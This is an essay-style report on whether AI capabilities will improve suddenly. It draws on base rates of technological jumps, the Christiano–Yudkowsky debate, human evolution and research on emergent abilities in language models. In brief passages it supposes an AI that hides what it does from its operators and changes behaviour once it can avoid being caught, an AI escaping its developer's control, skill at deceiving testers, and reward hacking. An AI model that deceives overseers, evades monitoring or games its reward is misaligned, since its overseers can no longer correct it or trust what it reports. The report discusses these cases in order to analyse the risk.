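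The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, he decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of them big, which gives a base rate of 24%. He also guessed that about a third of the 12 would count as large and robust on closer study, or 8% of all 50 technologies.

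A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three of the eight. If a similar share of Sempere's other big cases were discontinuities, the total would be roughly 5 of his 50 technologies, close to his own lower estimate.

Sempere's table also appears in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the discussion that included Christiano. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but much too high for a jump just as AI reaches human level, because a jump could come at any stage and most stages are irrelevant to the dispute. Shah added that many people had been working on AI for decades, and that nobody could point to a new physical principle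 likely to cause a jump. He also disputed some of Sempere's ratings, including aviation as a big jump, because the Wright brothers' aeroplane had little effect on anything most people cared about.

Shah is right that the stage matters, but the numbers depend a lot on how one allows for it. Sempere estimated that a technology prone to large, robust jumps has about a 1% chance of one each year. If about a tenth of technologies are prone to them, that makes 0.1% a year for a technology in general, or about 1% over a decade. AI Impacts also found 0.1% a year for its trends. (For AI, Sempere raised his figures to a 30% chance of being prone and 2% a year, which comes to about 6% over a decade, but he based this on his experience as a forecaster and not on any calculation.)

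Yearly rates are a poor guide for a fast-moving field, however, because many of the trends include centuries in which almost nothing happened. Human-level AI is a level of ability, not a date, so a better measure is the share of a technology's total progress that comes from jumps. In the AI Impacts data, large, robust jumps made up about 14% of total progress. If AI were typical of the technologies in that collection, there would be about a 14% chance of a century-sized jump carrying it past any given level, including the human one. The true figure is probably lower, because the collection contains many suspected jumps, but 14% is still much higher than the 1% figure from the same data.

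A hundred years of progress is also a strange threshold for AI. When bridge length jumped by that much, the result was one bridge much longer than the others. AI changes so quickly that a jump of five years' progress could leave governments and safety researchers with methods designed for far weaker systems, yet the investigation would not have counted it. A low rate of hundred-year jumps is therefore only weak evidence against smaller jumps that would still cause trouble.

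### When steady gains cross a line

Even if a technology improves steadily, its value can jump when it crosses a threshold. For example, a boat that gets 95% of the way to the next island isn't 95% as useful as one that arrives. This payoff-threshold argument is an objection to Christiano's second premise.

AI Impacts replies that people will spend more to reach a valuable threshold. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second instead of just under. A maker whose bullets reached only 100 metres a second would have a strong reason to go straight for 500, even if each gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. AI Impacts acknowledges that bullet speed would then jump, but value for money would hardly jump, because buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price.

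I'm not sure this reply helps much with AI. A laboratory that spends a hundred times as much to reach some valuable level of ability might get poor value for money, but it would still have the system. How dangerous the system is depends on what it can do, and that could still jump even if the reply is right. The reply also applies only to thresholds that people can see in advance and want to cross. No customer is paying for an AI that can just barely escape its developer's control, so competition won't make progress toward that threshold gradual.

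AI Impacts argues against expecting a sudden change at human level, where AI could start to replace people, because people differ widely in skill and AI will overtake them on different tasks at different times. That seems right for most work. A stronger argument for a sudden change is that an AI needs to be good enough at every part of a job to replace a person completely, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. The 1919 transatlantic flight followed this pattern. Planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't shorten Atlantic crossings until a plane had enough range to make the trip.

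AI Impacts responds that people can usually combine their own strengths with a machine's. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. This works when people can make use of the machine's strength. An aeroplane that could cover only half the Atlantic couldn't make a ship's crossing any faster. Likewise, a team can use little of the speed of an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person if its members still have to check each step. If the checking became unnecessary, the team would suddenly be able to use all of that speed.

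### Precursors that don't matter yet

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but thinks this settles very little. In an exchange published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says that one can always look back and find earlier systems that led up to a technology. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, had a predecessor that almost could, which was the same reactor an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but those were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed.

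The Chicago example shows that Christiano's first premise doesn't specify how much earlier the worse version will appear than the powerful one. The premise holds whether the interval is an hour or ten years, but only the ten years would give anyone time to react.

Yudkowsky also disputes the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, or the digital currency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. In his AI example, a system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave, because they would catch the rest. A slight improvement that let it hide everything could change its behaviour completely, because it would no longer risk being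 caught.

Christiano replies that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He thinks so few people were working on flight in 1903 because the reward for getting there first was small. On this account, a small team can make a sudden breakthrough when the result is worth little at first, but should rarely manage it when the result is worth billions, because many well-funded rivals are also trying.

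Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly describing different measures. The ability to fly appeared abruptly, and its effect on travel grew over decades. For AI, they disagree about whether the first system to cross some important line will be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which needed years of further work, or the atomic bomb of 1945, which was decisive as soon as it existed. Christiano's point about money favours the aeroplane comparison. In 2021 he estimated that spending on the relevant AI technologies was perhaps a billion dollars a year, and he expected it to rise until the main shortage was of skilled people. Yudkowsky doubts that more people would help as much as this suggests, because he thinks core research teams often stop benefiting from extra members beyond about fifty.

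### Does the record of other technologies apply to AI?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks the general record of technological progress hardly applies to AI. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he compared using it to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. Once you know you're in a bookshop, the average over all shops is irrelevant. General intelligence has already transformed the world once, in humans, and Bensinger sees no way to learn from steam engines and telescopes what a second kind would do.

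Shah thinks the record is a reasonable place to start. If one technology in twenty made a sudden large impact, he would start with about a 5% chance that AI will do the same, then adjust for anything special about AI. Nuclear weapons were special because they relied on new physics. Nobody would have expected a jump when ordinary bombs first became large enough to demolish a football stadium. Shah sees human-level AI as more like the larger ordinary bomb, because it may just be a scaled-up version of today's neural networks. He suspects that the real disagreement is over whether general intelligence is different in kind from what those networks already do.

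I think Shah has the stronger argument, though his 5% figure is less certain than it looks. Bensinger's bookshop example works because we know what bookshops sell, but we know much less about how intelligence responds to small improvements in design. Until we know more, the record of other technologies is some evidence. Human evolution is the most obvious candidate for better evidence, and it may support large jumps instead.

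The record is a fairly good guide to how much revenue AI will earn or how well it will do ordinary jobs, because many companies compete in these areas and can sell each small improvement. It is a worse guide to abilities that nobody is trying to sell, or that are useless until they are complete. It is very little help on the FOOM point, because none of the 38 trends involves a technology that designs its own successor.

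## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans show a threshold in intelligence?

The gap between chimpanzees and humans probably shows a threshold, but it seems to lie mostly in how well a species builds up knowledge over generations, and less in how intelligent each individual is. This makes the gap weaker evidence for a sudden jump in AI, because AI models start with the knowledge people have already built up.

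### Similar brains, very different results

The ancestors of chimpanzees and humans split about six million years ago. Humans have since flown to the moon, while chimpanzees still use simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites. Yet their brains have much the same parts, and the human brain has no extra part for engineering. The human brain is three or four times as large, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex (a region involved in planning). These changes came gradually, over hundreds of thousands of generations.

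Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat this as evidence of a threshold in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if many small improvements to a brain eventually had such a large effect in our ancestors, the same can probably happen with AI. The second step of the argument from degrees would then fail, because capability would have a threshold even though optimization power still came in degrees.

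AI models can also grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An unofficial estimate puts GPT-4, released about four years later, at 1.8 trillion. At that pace, model size triples every seven or eight months.

However, growing a thousandfold means growing fourfold about five times. If fourfold growth were enough to get from a chimpanzee to a human, AI models would have had several chances to make a similar leap. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that size is enough. They think nobody knows whether a similar leap in AI would take only a model three or four times larger, or an entirely different design and another decade of research.

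### What brain size shows

Yudkowsky put much less weight on brain size in his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that the fourfold difference "tells us very little", because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. An organ's size can change quickly when selection strongly favours it, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, into a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

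Comparisons with other animals also suggest that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on a broad set of tests, though their brains are a small fraction of the size.

Yudkowsky thought brain size was evidence against the argument some people make that an AI trying to improve itself would soon run out of computing power, because each further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more of it. Our ancestors' brains didn't have to grow a hundredfold to run algorithms that had improved over millions of years.

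He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Instead, brains grew as their algorithms improved, so he concluded that extra thinking must have remained worth the energy.

The mathematics of evolution supports this. If a mutation increases an animal's reproductive success by a fraction *s*, it has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to about 87,500 generations. So if each improvement to the brain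 had been worth far less than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

Reproductive success isn't the same as thinking ability, though. If our ancestors preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in cleverness could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the argument, but doubts that mate preference explains most of the record.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans could have arisen without a sudden jump. *Homo erectus* appeared about 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* 1.8 million years after that. Yudkowsky thinks steady returns would fit this timeline, especially if selection for intelligence became stronger over time. His 2013 argument is therefore better evidence that AI could keep improving quickly past human level than that it will improve in a sudden jump.

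### What natural selection favoured

Christiano accepts that human achievements took off quickly but doubts that we can learn much about AI from this. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that selection among chimpanzees hardly ever favoured technology, science or the sharing of knowledge. A chimpanzee that climbs a little better or has stronger allies may leave more offspring, while one that is slightly better at explaining how to crack nuts mostly helps its neighbours.

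Natural selection also favors a change only if it helps the animals that carry it now, even if it would eventually let their descendants dominate the planet. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building up knowledge but never spread. In human ancestors, the ability to build up knowledge became an advantage, and it improved rapidly.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If some ability makes an AI much more useful, they will try to add it early, even in a weak form. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise more smoothly in AI than it did in evolution. In its review of the arguments for a jump, AI Impacts similarly says that somebody breeding animals for human-like success could probably have produced ones with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities.

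In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Shah gives the analogy of a physics student who has never studied abstract algebra and suddenly needs it for research. The student learns it quickly because they already know a lot of mathematics from physics. Their ability in algebra jumps, while their ability in physics, which they were working on all along, improves steadily.

Yudkowsky replies that the human case is still evidence about how minds work. Evolution selected for making better hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brain could also do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. So there is at least one point at which a fairly small change to a mind brings a huge range of new abilities. Christiano's explanation of why evolution reached that point abruptly doesn't guarantee that AI developers will reach it gradually.

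### Will developers select for the right abilities?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo says he thinks developers could miss important abilities too. He gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. As a precedent, he notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticized an early version. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

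Cheaper computing could make such an oversight more important. Suppose researchers miss a better way for AI to learn from experience. When computers were slow, it might have produced a slightly better chess program, but if it is found when a laboratory has enormous data centres, the first system to use it could be far ahead of the rest. Ngo thinks this is plausible because AI researchers now mostly look for ideas that make good use of computing power, not ones that replace it.

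Ngo's other concern is that developers can't always train for what they want. A year of management, for example, is harder to mark than a short mathematics answer. A laboratory might train its AI on whatever it can mark and hope that broader abilities follow. These would then be a side effect, as science was in human evolution, and could appear just as abruptly.

Shah replies that gradual progress depends on which systems people keep, not on how clever they are at designing them. Even if developers had no more foresight than natural selection, their systems would gradually become more useful as long as they kept choosing the more useful ones. He adds that cleverer researchers should be more likely to cause jumps, because they make the fundamental discoveries.

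Shah is probably right about usefulness, because customers notice it even when no test measures it. Ngo's concern applies more to abilities that neither customers nor developers are watching, such as skill at deceiving the people who run the tests. Ngo says his argument moved him only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Individual intelligence or accumulated culture?

The threshold may be in the ability to build up knowledge over generations, rather than in individual intelligence. No single person could invent a modern bicycle from nothing, starting with how to find and smelt the ore. People can make bicycles because each generation learned from the one before and added something. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes its "ratchet effect", in which new inventions build on earlier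 ones instead of replacing knowledge that has been lost.

In the best-known experiment on this question, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or reaching it with a stick. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what a person was trying to do.

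| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

The chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on physical tasks like these as well as on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special early talent for learning from others, and that most of our other advantages develop from it.

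The result is weaker than it looks, however, because the experiment compared children aged two and a half with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Matching much older animals could be a sign of greater individual ability, and a child's brain still has many years to develop. The experiment can't show how much of what children later gain comes from growing up and how much comes from being taught.

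Researchers also dispute whether the social tests were fair. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies of this kind compare European children with captive apes that have little experience of how Europeans interact. A child who has spent two years playing pointing games with adults has an advantage when a human experimenter points at a cup. Herrmann's apes lived in sanctuaries and other centres where they had close contact with people, but that isn't the same as growing up in a human family.

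Later experiments show that chimpanzees can learn more from each other than many researchers had thought. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups a box that released food if an animal pulled out a drawer, held it open, put a wooden ball in it and pushed it shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each group, and 14 others learned to do it after watching. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar ability in insects, so the ability to copy what one couldn't invent can't fully explain human success.

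Chimpanzees seem to have more trouble than humans building on what they have learned. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees that knew a laborious way to get a token from a box watched another animal use a better one. Only a small minority switched, although most did once the experimenters made the old method much worse. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave children aged three to five a similar test in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most adopted the better method. Children also help each other more. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which advanced solutions to a puzzle box spread among children, who taught, copied and shared, but not among chimpanzees or capuchin monkeys.

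These are mostly differences of degree. That fits the claim in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* that human culture grew from foundations we share with other apes. The evidence for cumulative culture in wild chimpanzees is modest and mostly indirect. It includes their local methods of cracking nuts and extracting honey.

### How small differences could cause a large one

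If apes have most of the ingredients of culture, it's puzzling that they have so little of it. Ngo considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

- Advanced culture isn't very useful to animals with weaker memory, abstraction and social skills than ours (40%).
- It would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it (45%).
- It is too complex for such animals to acquire (15%).

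Christiano's argument fits best if the gap comes from a lack of selection. If culture is instead useless or impossible below a certain level of ability, the threshold lies in the abilities themselves, and developers might encounter it however carefully they choose their goals.

One reason culture might suddenly become useful is that small improvements in copying accuracy have large effects. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before one gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred.

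The effect is even greater if old skills lead to new ones. Suppose two groups each start with 50 skills and, in each generation, invent 8 new ones for every 100 they already have. If one group also loses 10 in every 100 each generation, it will have about 7 left after a hundred generations. If the other loses only 5 in every 100, it will have about 960, even though the members of the two groups may be almost equally intelligent.

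This is a real threshold, but a group that has just crossed it gains knowledge very slowly. At a net gain of 0.1% per generation, the number of skills takes about 700 generations to double, or more than 17,000 years.

Accurate copying may not be the crucial ingredient, however. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked chains of people to build baskets for carrying rice. Some could examine earlier baskets but couldn't watch anyone make one or be taught how. Their copies weren't very faithful, but their baskets still improved over time by about as much as the other groups' did. The participants probably had some idea what makes a good basket, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a less intelligent animal could manage without accurate copying.

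The archaeological record also suggests a slow start, so if our ancestors crossed a threshold in intelligence, the results took a very long time to appear. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that an early tradition of stone tools began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, the earliest evidence of cumulative culture is from roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, when people began to make things like stone-tipped spears. Farming came more than 100,000 years after that.

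### AI models start with human culture

Chimpanzees lack both a large store of shared knowledge and the skills to use one. The skills are of little use without that knowledge, which never builds up without the skills. Human ancestors had to develop both together, which may be why their progress was slow for so long and then so fast.

A language model's training data already includes textbooks, arguments and instructions for repairing washing machines, so each small improvement in its ability to understand them makes it more useful immediately. If culture explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, AI developers have no obvious reason to expect the same leap, because that culture already exists when they train a model.

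Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. They say language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AIs had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and rejects the whole inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI.

But AI may be able to share knowledge in ways that humans can't. A surgeon can't copy ten years of training into a thousand colleagues overnight. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky imagines thousands of telepathic Einsteins and suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold. He also gives the counterargument that the first 1% could matter more than all the rest. A tribe that can share a little knowledge has a huge advantage over one that can share none, while perfect sharing might add much less.

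Longer reasoning is another possible source of rapid gains. A participant in the 2021 discussion *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* suggests that making fewer mistakes per step could disproportionately improve work such as programming and management. For example, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. The success rate rises smoothly as the error rate falls, so this large gain would be a jump only if the error rate itself fell suddenly.

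Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining argument is that AI may lack some other ability. Perhaps human intelligence needed many abilities to be good enough at once, and AI lacks just one of them, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Once a laboratory added that ability, its AI could pull ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest there could be a dozen candidates for the missing ability and don't claim to know which is right.

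This could be true, but as with the FOOM point, a missing piece would be hard to detect in advance. In the 2021 discussion, Ngo complained that Yudkowsky had no compelling account of the main mental difference between chimpanzees and humans. Without such an account, it's hard to tell a missing piece from an ordinary weakness that will shrink a little each year.

If an AI lacks some ability, people can often make up for it, for example by keeping notes for an AI with a poor memory. The economic value of AI may therefore rise smoothly even if its ability to work without people improves in jumps.

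### What one case can show

Human evolution shows that gradual changes in brains can lead to an enormous change in what a species achieves. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because it is only one case and wasn't chosen at random. Any species able to write about the question must already have gone through such a change.

It's also hard to say how much of the change was in individual ability. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. But Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Both claims are plausible, and if science needs both capable individuals and a culture to teach them, we can't separate how much each contributed.

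The clearest jump from chimpanzees to humans was in what groups achieved. No living species has technology halfway between the sticks chimpanzees use to catch termites and human spacecraft, partly because the species in between, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Their tools suggest that even group achievement passed through many intermediate stages.

Human progress became much faster because people can spread an idea within a lifetime, while a useful gene takes hundreds of generations to spread. Christiano thinks culture overtook genes as the main source of progress when the two were about equally fast, which would make the transition fairly smooth. Yudkowsky disagrees. If Christiano is right, human evolution is a precedent for progress that accelerates without a jump. That would still be alarming in AI, where a new generation takes months instead of decades.

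## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

AI models gain some individual abilities suddenly, but many of the jumps that researchers first reported came from the way they scored the tests. Such jumps are easier to study in AI than in human evolution, because researchers can train hundreds of models that differ only in size, data or training time. Most of these experiments use small models, though, and the largest AI systems may behave differently.

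### The first reports

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

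In one test, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, did better than chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters. So if a large model fails at something, an even larger one may still succeed.

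But the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues described a method of training models to follow instructions. The method made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse. Another team soon got much the same ability from smaller models with a different design.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from harsh scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the 20th power.

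| Accuracy on each step | Average mistakes in 20 steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

A researcher would see steady improvement when counting mistakes, but would see a useless model become a good one when counting only perfect answers. A short test makes the jump look even larger. With 100 tasks, the model in the top row has about a 31% chance of completing none, so it could easily appear to lack the ability entirely.

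Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they scored the same answers by roughly how many digits were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the original scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved one of two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability, so raising that option from 10% to 45% earns no credit if a wrong option has 50%.

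Progress this steep still isn't a discontinuity. To go from 10% to 90% success on the 20-step task, a model must make mistakes about 20 times less often on each step. A 1,000-step task needs a similar reduction, starting from a much lower error rate. If each new model made half as many mistakes per step as the last, this improvement would take more than four models. It can look like a single leap when researchers test only a few model sizes. For example, the largest GPT-3 model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested was 26 times the size of the next largest.

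### When the harsh score is the right one

All-or-nothing scoring is the better measure when an almost complete success is worth little, as with the boat that gets 95% of the way to the next island. Similarly, an AI trying to break into a computer network may need every step to work, and an operator might notice a failed attempt before it can try again. But if an AI writes a report with one wrong figure, a colleague can correct the figure and use the rest.

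The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that accuracy is often the right final measure but a poor guide to hidden progress. A model's error rate on each step is useful for forecasting, but whether it can finish the whole task may matter more for judging danger. If researchers track only finished tasks, gradual progress can take them by surprise.

This complicates the second step of the argument from degrees. Capability can rise very steeply with small improvements in accuracy, even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly. But people could predict the rise if they measured the right thing.

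### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Some jumps remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared exam results with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. The probability that the models gave to the right answer, which can rise by any amount, followed the same pattern.

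A flat score can also hide changes that cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones, so the total hardly moved. Performance then dipped on the easy questions and recovered on the hard ones. The total rose sharply once the models started improving on the easy questions again. Wu and Lo used these separate trends to predict when the total would rise.

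The clearest sudden changes occur within the training of a single model. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to do arithmetic that wraps around, as it does on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 97 hours, and in the best-known experiment the task was division. They trained the network on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half.

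Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training problems right. It had apparently memorized them, because it showed almost no sign of being able to solve unseen problems until about step 100,000. By around step 1,000,000 it was solving nearly all of those too, a delayed improvement called grokking. Giving partial credit would not have helped predict this, because on a continuous measure of error the network got worse at the unseen problems for most of the delay.

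Inside such networks, the change is more gradual. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned addition on a clock, and found that it used trigonometric identities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this method developed steadily while the test score was still flat. The score jumped once the method was complete and the network shed the parts that had memorized answers. But the researchers could measure this hidden progress only because they had already worked out the finished method. It's much harder to measure progress toward an ability nobody has seen yet.

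Grokking also depends on unusual conditions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) describes it as a race between memorizing the training problems and learning the general rule. Larger models memorize faster, so they are more likely to memorize first and learn the rule later. Smaller models often learned the rule with no delay. Clocks with more hours provide more training problems, and Song and Ye predicted that no size of model would grok consistently above about 168 hours. Their tests with 197 and 199 hours supported this.

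Language models see far more varied data and repeat much less of it, but they can show a milder form of the same delay. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested their grammar. For five of the six kinds of grammar that met their criteria, the main 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy first on examples whose key phrases had appeared in the training text, and only later on the rest. The whole process took fewer than 2,000 training steps, so the delay was tiny compared with that in the clock experiment. The researchers chose kinds of grammar in which they could measure a transition, so the result doesn't show how common such delays are.

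### Different runs of the same model

Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. A number called a random seed determines the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data, so two models with the same design but different seeds can end up with different abilities.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring can't fully explain the split. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

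AI developers usually train only one model at each large size, so they can easily mistake a gradual rise in the chance that a model learns an ability for a sudden jump. The same mistake is possible with soufflés, which either rise or collapse. A baker's success rate might be 30% in one oven, 50% in a better one and 70% in the best. Someone who baked one soufflé in each oven might see a failure and then two successes, and conclude that the second oven had crossed a threshold.

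Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Models with one or two layers never learned to add the longer numbers well, while some with three layers did. This minimum size was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so it is easy to miss in a chart with one model per size.

To test larger models, the researchers took Qwen2.5, an existing language model, reset its last layer in 80 different ways and trained it further. When the model had 500 million parameters and 10% of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, some versions learned to answer in the right format and others scored close to zero. With 1.5 billion parameters, all of them learned the format. So part of a jump in scores on an exam like MMLU may come from a model learning how to give an answer, rather than suddenly acquiring knowledge.

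*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of sudden gains in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. Every model of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

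Within each run, the probability of the right answer usually stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. These copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart (0.7% of the full training). The jump came when the model learned which earlier words to pay attention to. When the researchers transferred some of these attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump, that copy immediately gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the model itself changed suddenly.

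Even so, a model can gain every ability suddenly and still improve smoothly overall, just as a bowl of popcorn fills gradually though each kernel pops suddenly. An AI's general capability would jump only if it gained many abilities at once, or gained one that many others depended on. These experiments show that individual abilities can have thresholds, but provide little evidence that general capability has one.

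### Can researchers predict the jumps?

Researchers can sometimes predict a sudden gain in ability by tracking a change that comes before it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each learned to recognize a sequence it had seen before and continue it. A part of the model that looks back at the previous word always developed first. By tracking it, Howe could predict the new ability about 975 steps ahead, or roughly 15% of training. Using the training loss, the ability could be predicted only about 50 steps ahead.

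Howe then held the forecasting rule constant and tested it on new models. It predicted the timing to within a 300-step window for all 10 models with one new setup and 9 out of 10 with another. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful for a different reason, the rule gave a false alarm for all 10 models that were unable to gain the main ability. Combining two signals prevented these false alarms. Changes to other training settings could more than double the warning time, so Howe had to replace the fixed warning time of 975 steps with a proportion of the time needed to gain the ability.

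Two other methods use small models to predict what larger ones will be able to do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates by letting a model try many times. It can detect that a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, where an ordinary test would record a zero. The other method gives small models extra training on a task to estimate how large a model would need to be to do it without that training.

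All of these methods require researchers to choose an ability in advance, so they are less helpful for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

### Stronger optimizers and flawed goals

A model's behaviour can also change suddenly when it gets better at optimizing a flawed goal. Developers often train AI by rewarding it for a high score on some measure of success. If the measure is imperfect, the AI may find a way to score highly without doing what the developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Similarly, some call centre staff may hang up on customers if they are paid to keep calls short.

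Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and a video game. They compared weaker and stronger AIs, mainly by varying model size. With five of the rewards, stronger AIs did worse at the real goal, and in four of those cases the decline was sharp.

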